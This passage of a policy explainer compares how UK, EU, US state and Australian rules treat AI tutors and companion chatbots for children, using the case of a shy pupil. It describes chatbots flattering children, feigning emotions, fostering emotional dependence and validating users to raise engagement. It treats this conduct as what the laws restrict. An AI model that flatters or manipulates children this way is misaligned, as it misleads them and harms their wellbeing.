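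The tutor could still be gentle. "That sum catches a lot of people, and there's no rush" would probably be acceptable because it doesn't claim feelings, whereas "I'm so proud of you for coming back" would not be. Kim's friend-like chatbot, which told pupils that it cared and would always be there, would break several of the rules. A permanent Dora-like character would also be hard to justify in a school tutor.

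The rules on manipulation exclude flattery, guilt, unjustified confidence and pressure to keep up with classmates. A supplier that makes its tutor sound mechanical must therefore still stop it from agreeing with everything pupils write. That is sensible, given Cheng and colleagues' finding that a neutral tone doesn't make flattery harmless. The Department also expects the tutor to offer hints first and to give a full solution only after a pupil has made a genuine attempt. So the tutor can accommodate a child who goes quiet by making the next step smaller, but it shouldn't do the sum for her.

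To limit dependence, products should set time limits that pupils can't bypass. They should not change how they respond when a pupil tries to leave, and they should remind pupils that AI can't replace human relationships, for instance by suggesting that they ask a classmate or teacher. For an inhibited child, this suggestion is close to the encouragement good therapy programmes provide, but a stock message every ten minutes will help less than a specific suggestion that somebody follows up.

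Under these standards, suppliers should not cultivate a relationship with pupils, but they should monitor each pupil for signs of one, such as repeated greetings, reluctance to end a session, or talk about family and feelings. They should also report every pupil's level of engagement to teachers and alert the school's safeguarding lead to worrying patterns. A school tutor will therefore collect much of the information a company could use to infer temperament. The Department says suppliers should store the minimum, let only authorised staff see it, and use it for nothing else, which rules out using it to choose the tutor's tone.

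Most of the warning signs also concern pupils who stay too long or say too much. Maya, who types nothing for two minutes and closes the program, might not trigger any of them. A teacher who relied on the alerts could hear about a chatty pupil who likes greeting the tutor but miss a shy one who is giving up.

The two sets of rules would probably treat some common features as follows.

| What the tutor does | Children's Code | School standards |
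|---|---|---|
| Chooses the next sum from Maya's earlier mistakes | May be core to the service | Acceptable as personalised learning |
| Infers that she is shy and stores the label | Profiling, off by default | Doubtful unless directly relevant to her learning |
| Tells every pupil "I missed you" | Outside the code if it uses no personal data | Not acceptable |
| Sends her a message because she has stopped using it | Likely to be a detrimental use of data | Not acceptable if it aims to increase use |
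| Helps her rehearse asking to join a game | Depends on what it stores | Possible as marked, time-limited role-play |

The Department lists customised learning pathways among the ordinary uses of AI in schools, so its standards favour adapting the teaching and leave little room for adapting the tutor's personality. The classroom evidence roughly supports the same approach. The Department also expects suppliers to support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", which no company could yet provide for a tutor that matches its personality to a pupil's temperament.

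Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet these standards. The standards don't apply to a tutor that Maya's mother buys for use at home, where nobody has to set a time limit or alert a safeguarding lead.

### Rules in other countries

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or movements. A school tutor that used a camera to infer that Maya was embarrassed would break the ban, but one that inferred this from the words she typed probably would not, because the content of a text isn't biometric. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban support this reading, but they class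 the way a person types as biometric, so a system that inferred her mood from her typing rhythm could still be banned.

The ban also applies only to emotions and intentions, while shyness is a lasting trait. A company could argue that a system that classified children's temperament from their voices did not infer emotion, though the system would probably have to detect signs of fear or unease to do so. The ban also does not cover a tutor that a family chooses to use at home. The EU's general data protection law still applies in all these cases, and it defines profiling in much the same way as the UK's.

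In the United States, the main federal rule, under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), generally requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. Companies need separate consent to share a child's data with third parties unless the sharing is integral to the service, and they may not keep the data indefinitely.

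Unlike the UK code, COPPA does not require profiling to be off by default. Once Maya's mother had agreed to the tutor's data practices, the company could switch on temperament profiling without asking Maya, provided its notice to parents covered it. COPPA would not protect a 13-year-old. Some US states have added laws on how chatbots may behave with children.

Australia is about to adopt a stricter code. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) has until 10 December 2026 to register it, and at the start of the month the OAIC's *Children’s Online Privacy Code* still described registration as a future step. The March 2026 draft would let services collect only "strictly necessary" information from a child by default, according to *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons. Other uses would need time-limited consent, from a parent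 if the child is under 15, and children could ask services to destroy their information. A temperament label would therefore expire unless someone renewed consent, which is a useful safeguard because temperament changes. The final text may differ, and the duties may begin after registration. *The kids are online*, a guide by the law firm Ashurst, suggests that the code could cover educational tools.

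In October 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its *Children's privacy code*, which also includes avoiding profiling among its expectations of companies.

The Children and AI Design Code, a voluntary code published in 2025 by the 5Rights Foundation, covers more of an AI system's behaviour than these privacy rules do. 5Rights is a children's rights charity founded by Beeban Kidron, who had earlier led the campaign in Parliament for the UK's Children's Code. The newer code asks developers to identify and reduce risks to children at each stage of an AI system's life, from its first design to its retirement. A team following it would have to consider how a personality matched to a child's temperament affects the child's friendships, as well as what data the matching needs. But no regulator enforces the code, and companies with little need of it are probably the most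 likely to adopt it.

### Do the rules keep help from shy children?

Strict data rules could deprive children of useful help. The ICO makes privacy the default because many children never change their settings. By the same reasoning, most children would never switch on a helpful feature. A timid child may be the last to explore a menu or ask an adult about it, so the children the feature is meant to help could be the least likely to get it. The ICO also defines a child's best interests as "whatever is best for that individual child", which seems to support getting to know the child.

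The ICO's "off by default" rule still allows a company to offer the feature, explain it and let families choose. The company can switch the feature on from the start if it has a compelling reason grounded in children's interests. In *Common data processing activities that can impact children's rights*, the ICO accepts that services use profiles to offer features suited to a child's capabilities and needs, and that some of this profiling can support children's rights.

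This is a good answer for now, because it puts the burden of proof on the company. If a trial found that shy children learned far more with temperament profiling and that other children were no worse off, a company might have its compelling reason, but no such trial exists. Most of the help that seems likely to benefit Maya, such as extra time on a new task, doesn't require a profile.

The rules make research harder. A company that doesn't know which of its users are shy can't tell whether its tutor serves them badly. It might see that the average child improves and never notice that quiet children drop out. Comparing children whose families turned profiling on with those whose families left it off wouldn't help much, since the first group might have more attentive parents or more worries to begin with.

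The company could instead invite several hundred families to join a study in which parents complete a temperament questionnaire. It would store the answers separately from the system that runs the tutor, which would not need them. Researchers could then compare how shy and bold children fare, publish the result and delete the individual scores. Families outside the study would provide no extra data.

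## New York and California laws on how chatbots may behave with children

Privacy law may not cover a toy that tells every child "I missed you". In September and October 2026, the governors of California and New York signed laws that regulate such remarks directly. Both laws protect everyone under 18 and cover what a chatbot claims to be, how it praises a child and what it does with earlier conversations. New York bans a list of features, while California sets cautious defaults that parents can change and requires companies to look for risks and reduce them.

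### What New York bans

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any "covered AI companion". The term includes any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language, by text or voice, and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if it doesn't offer friendship. ChatGPT and a tutor that answers Maya's questions about subtraction both meet the definition.

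There are three exemptions. One covers systems that businesses use internally. The others cover customer service and "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics. None mentions tutoring. The maker of a program that discusses only maths could call it technical assistance, but that would be an unusual way to describe teaching a child arithmetic. Relying on that interpretation would be risky until the attorney general or a court accepted it.

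A company can offer the banned features only to users it has confirmed are adults. Gioino (2026) points out in *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action* that the bans therefore also protect anyone whose age the company hasn't confirmed. Until the state's detailed rules on age checks take effect, a company can take a user's word that she is a child but not that she is an adult.

The law lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. Some concern sexual content, self-harm, drugs, or encouraging a child to keep secrets or isolate herself. The six below affect a tutor's personality most. The examples are invented.

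| A chatbot may not | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | "I'm so happy you came back!" |
| Imply a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure | "You can always count on me, I'm your friend." |
| Give personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if asked | "I think fractions are more fun than subtraction." |
| Flatter the child or be sycophantic | "You're a genius!" after an easy sum |
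| Ask about the child's emotions unprompted | "Are you feeling sad today?" |
| Use personal matters from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago | "Is your grandmother out of hospital yet?" |

Kim's friend-like chatbot would break at least the first two rules. The second could also restrict an ordinary tutoring program, because one that introduces itself as "your maths tutor" arguably implies both a professional relationship and a teacher's authority. The legislature probably had fake therapists and coaches in mind, but the wording has no exception for teaching.

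The bill was originally stricter in some ways. The January version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me" and let injured people sue. Lawmakers dropped both provisions, so a tutor can say "I found an easier example". They also narrowed a ban on chatbots presenting themselves as any character, so the final law covers only characters that are human, are alive or have human emotions. A tutor that played Dora, a human girl, would still seem to break the law, but one that played a cartoon robot and claimed no life or feelings might not.

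The bill became stricter on flattery. The January version banned it only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, and the final law has no such condition. The law doesn't define flattery, though. "Yes, 26 is right, and you traded the ten correctly" is accurate feedback and should be allowed. "You're so good at this" is harder to classify, particularly when said to a child who has just got her first sum right after four mistakes.

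These laws still allow a tutor to be gentle. It can be patient, offer a hint, joke about raiding the tens or tell Maya that there is no rush. England's standards for school chatbots, which are only guidance, already recommend a similar manner.

### What California leaves to parents

California's bill against flattery by children's chatbots, SB 1119, became law on 10 September 2026 as Adam's Law. Several published analyses describe earlier drafts, which differ from the version the state filed as law.

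SB 1119 applies to "companion chatbots", a term from SB 243, a 2025 California law. A companion chatbot gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), whether a chatbot qualifies depends on what it can do, not on how its maker markets it, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The definition excludes chatbots used solely for purposes such as customer service, research or productivity (Digital Policy Alert, *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*). SB 1119 also exempts colleges that provide a chatbot only for education, but not schools that do the same.

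A tutor that can discuss only maths may fall outside this definition, but one that chats about Maya's hamster and asks about it the next week is probably covered. A program needs some memory to sustain a relationship, so adding memory to a tutor could bring it under the law.

From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must start them with the following settings:

- Memory of earlier conversations is off.
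- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use of the company's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay as they are if no parent has linked an account. Maya couldn't switch on her tutor's memory in California, although the UK's Children's Code lets a child switch on optional profiling herself. California's rules are looser for users aged 16 and 17, who can reopen stored conversations if the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The law also appears to let companies turn memory on by default for this age group if they have effective safeguards.

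The law defines memory as incorporating earlier conversations into later ones. It makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user, maintain the device's configuration, or "enable user preferences, including, but not limited to, educational settings".

That exception probably covers custom instructions, the standing directions a user can give a chatbot about its manner. The law doesn't mention them, but an instruction saved by Maya or her mother, such as "use short sentences and don't rush me", would be a preference in the ordinary sense. The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July would have required controls for parents to set preferences for how the chatbot interacts with their child. The final law requires controls over the four default settings and, for children under 16, a way to block the chatbot.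 A parent may therefore be able to switch on memory but not choose a quieter manner.

Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, suggesting that she needs to come back often, or claiming to understand her because of a special relationship between them. This last rule is the closest either state comes to regulating the sales pitch of a companion that adapts to a child. Under it, a chatbot could probably say "I've noticed you like more time" once a parent had turned memory on, but it couldn't say "Nobody understands you like I do."

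California restricts only praise or flattery that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", which gives a tutor more room to encourage a discouraged child than New York's ban does. New York's ban also includes sycophancy. California's July draft did too, and defined it as validating a user's preferences or desires mainly to increase engagement, but the final text leaves it out. A chatbot might therefore comply with California's rule if it misled Maya without praising her, for example by calmly agreeing that her friend was entirely to blame for a quarrel.

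### Monday's silence on Tuesday

The tutor could respond in several ways when Maya opens the program on Tuesday evening, after Monday's mistake and two-minute silence. The table applies if the tutor counts as a companion chatbot in California and nobody has switched on its memory.

| What the tutor does | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Sets another sum that involves trading a ten | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
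| Uses a softer tone from the start because she went quiet | Doubtful | Probably not allowed |
| Says, "You went quiet yesterday. Were you upset?" | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Waits longer because her mother chose that setting | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Waits longer if she goes quiet again | Allowed | Allowed |

The direct question is the clearest case. In New York, the tutor would be asking about Maya's emotions unprompted and using information about her wellbeing from an earlier session. The ban covers any previous session, even one less than twelve hours earlier. In California, the tutor would be using an earlier conversation without a parent's permission, which her mother could give. New York's law has no provision for parents to allow a banned feature.

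It should be clearer whether a tutor may set a similar sum. New York's rule on memory covers "matters personal to the user", which the law doesn't define. A mistake in subtraction is schoolwork, and a tutor that couldn't remember it would be of little use. In the January version, the rule was one item in a list of ways to simulate companionship, so a company could have argued that remembering a sum doesn't simulate companionship. The final law lists the rule separately, which weakens that argument.

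California's exception for "educational settings" should help, but the phrase has two meanings. It could refer to settings in the program, such as difficulty level, or to places where children are taught. The same law uses the phrase in the second sense when it exempts colleges. If a court read it that way here too, a school's tutor might be allowed to remember Maya's level, while one her mother bought for home might not. The words "including, but not limited to" should protect the home tutor if its record counts as a user preference.

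The softer tone is the most relevant case for adapting to temperament. New York bans *using* the information, so the tutor can break the rule without mentioning Monday. If the program softens its tone because it takes the pause as a sign of distress, it is treating the pause as information about Maya's wellbeing, though the company could argue that a two-minute pause is just a measurement of time. A stored label such as "shy" or "anxious" would be even harder to defend. The company could then argue only that it inferred the label, while the law covers information acquired "from the user". In California, a preference that the program guessed from a pause probably doesn't qualify for the exception, because nobody expressed it.

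A setting that Maya's mother chooses avoids most of these difficulties. In New York, the information comes from her mother rather than from Maya, and in California the setting is clearly a preference. Both states also let the tutor respond to what Maya does during the current session. It can wait when she goes quiet, as long as it doesn't ask how she feels.

New York's attorney general can clarify these points by making rules and can add to the list of banned features, but the law takes effect even if no rules are ready. California's law doesn't direct anyone to define educational settings, so the courts will probably have to define them.

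### A tutor that starts afresh each day

Under the stricter reading of New York's law, Maya's tutor could learn during a session that she needs more time, but it would have to learn this again the next day. Starting over each day would also protect children from lasting mistakes. The program that labelled Leo shy when he had a cold could still misjudge him, but it would drop the label by the next day.

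The same rule would hinder the most promising use of a companion for an inhibited child. Suppose Maya has used the companion to rehearse asking a girl in her class to join a game. If it later asks, "How did it go with the girl you wanted to play with?", it is using a personal matter from an earlier session, which New York appears to ban. The law would still allow the rehearsal, which is the comfortable part of the exercise, but not the follow-up that is meant to lead Maya to other children.

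The tutor could reply if Maya brought the subject up herself, but a child who has avoided the girl all day may well avoid talking about her too. Her mother could instead type a short note at the start of each session, such as "Yesterday we agreed she would say hello at break." The tutor could probably use the note because it would be provided in that session. This is more work, but it keeps an adult in charge of the plan, as in Cool Little Kids. In California, her mother could turn memory on and let the program keep track.

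Some teenagers would also notice the loss. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. New York still lets a chatbot respond when a young person raises a problem, but he would have to explain it again the next day. He might then talk to a person who remembers, or give up on explaining, perhaps depending on whether he has such a person.

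According to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Hochul described the rule as stopping chatbots from keeping sensitive information about a minor's health. The rule's text only bans using that information in later sessions, so a company could comply while still storing the transcripts.

### Risk assessments, audits and fines

From July 2027, California will also require a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new companion chatbot or substantially changes an existing one. Adding a feature that detects temperament would probably count as a substantial change. The company must evaluate specific harms, including "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child", and document what it did to reduce the risks.

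The phrase "reasonable child" could be a problem for shy children. A companion might do most children no harm but lead a few inhibited ones to gradually stop seeing their friends. The July draft told companies to consider children's known vulnerabilities and differences between age groups. The final text omits this instruction, so a company could perhaps satisfy the law with tests on average users. Gradual withdrawal from friends also may not count as severe harm.

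Companies must have an independent audit of their compliance by 1 January 2029, or before release for chatbots that come out later, and every two years after that. The law contains two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on what happens to another bill, AB 1405, but these dates are the same in both. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Many makers of children's tutors and toys probably fall below that limit, so the first audits will mostly cover the largest companies.

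The changeover also seems to leave a gap. SB 243 requires chatbots to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. SB 1119 repeals this and SB 243's other rules for minors in January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July.

New York requires no risk assessments or audits and relies on penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Its attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. California's penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a tutor broke a rule once with each of 1,000 children, California's maximum penalty would be $5 million if the violations were negligent and $15 million if they were intentional. New York's law doesn't specify whether each child or each improper reply counts as a violation, so its maximum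 would be $25 million under the first reading and could be higher under the second.

The two states also differ in how they treat accidents. Because a language model's output is hard to predict, even a well-designed tutor may occasionally tell a child "I'm proud of you". California requires reasonable measures, so one slip doesn't necessarily break the law. New York bans design features that produce such remarks "at any point" in a conversation. A company could argue that a stray sentence isn't a design feature, but it might not win.

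Children in California, or their parents, can sue over some violations if the child suffered actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress, which would be hard to prove for a child who has just become a little more solitary. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the new law.

### Should tutors be exempt?

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the New York bill, and the attorney general's office helped to write it. Common Sense Media campaigned for the law and wanted it to cover more than companion apps. In its May fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the group argues that children who begin with homework and later turn to personal subjects are more likely to take a chatbot's replies as advice from a trusted friend. If so, exempting educational chatbots would exclude some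 of the programs that children trust most from the law.

This is plausible, and it fits the Georgetown team's view that trust in a character affects more than learning. But the fact sheet gives no figure for how often children go from asking for homework help to confiding in a chatbot. Its statistic that nearly three-quarters of teenagers have tried an AI companion doesn't measure harm or cover tutors.

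The Business Council, which represents employers in New York, opposed the bill. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which addressed an earlier draft, the Council complained that the definition covered tutoring, reading and language-learning programs and that the bill had no exemption for education. It warned that poorer pupils who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose the most if companies withdrew their products. It also said the bill would ban harmless remarks, such as a tutor telling a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer."

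Lawmakers later removed two of the provisions the Council objected to, the ban on "I" and the right of individuals to sue. The definition is still broad, and the bill still has no exemption for education. Telling a pupil they did a great job is still risky because the tutor presents it as an opinion, although "That answer is correct, and your working is clear" tells the pupil more. The Council's claim that the bill would "effectively ban" minors from useful tools is overstated, because a company can remove the banned features and keep the lessons. But some companies may decide that excluding everyone under 18 is cheaper.

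The Council also wanted companies to be liable only if a chatbot had actually deceived someone, which would protect a company whose chatbot kept disclosing that it was an AI. But the Amsterdam and Cheng experiments suggest that people can grow close to a chatbot or be misled by it even when they know it is a machine.

CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), from a trade association of technology companies, went further and told Hochul that the bill would in effect eliminate AI tutoring with adaptive personalisation. The bill probably would not eliminate tutors that adapt to a child's mistakes, though its wording leaves some doubt. CCIA's claim is closer to the truth for tutors that adapt day to day to a child's feelings or temperament. CCIA treats both kinds of adaptation as valuable, but only adapting to mistakes has much evidence behind it. CCIA also wanted the law to cover only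 children under 13, which would have excluded most of the ages in Kim's study.

A narrower exemption could meet both sides' main concerns. New York already exempts chatbots for research and technical assistance if they can't respond on other topics, and lawmakers could add tutoring on the same condition. A tutor that discusses only schoolwork can't easily become a confidant. The condition would need one exception, so that a child who mentioned self-harm would get help.

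In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues for narrow rules. Ambrose recommends parental controls, clear definitions with exemptions, and more research, and opposes age checks for all users, time limits, and laws that "scapegoat sycophancy". The argument most relevant to temperament is that parental controls allow for differences between children and families better than uniform bans do. For example, a parent may know that her son needs to be reminded of yesterday's plan, or that her daughter would take the reminder as criticism.

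California partly follows this approach by letting parents lift its default time limits. The approach works only for children whose parents link an account and understand the choices. Parents and teachers also agree only weakly about how inhibited a child is, which shows that a parent sees only part of the child's life. And parental controls do little about flattery, because a parent who isn't reading the conversation won't know that the chatbot is taking her child's side. It is therefore reasonable to apply some limits to every child, even if parents decide about memory.

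In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Tuesday's softer tone is a good example. A cautious company might respond by giving its tutor a flat tone and limiting its memory with everyone, even where the law would allow more. The attorney general could prevent much of this by publishing examples of what a tutor can remember and how it can encourage a pupil.

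### Other states

New York and California were also the first two states to regulate AI companions, with laws that took effect in November 2025 and January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, before Adam's Law and S9051B were signed. Three were in force, and the other nine, including those of Colorado, Connecticut and Washington, take effect in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to help. Ten have extra protections for minors, which generally include measures against sexual content, manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. Connecticut's is among the strictest, because it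 forbids companies to offer minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with some exceptions, so they may apply to tutors that California's law does not cover. A company that sells one tutor nationwide may find it simplest to follow the strictest rules everywhere, and then even children in states with no such law would get a tutor that keeps no memory of them from one day to the next.
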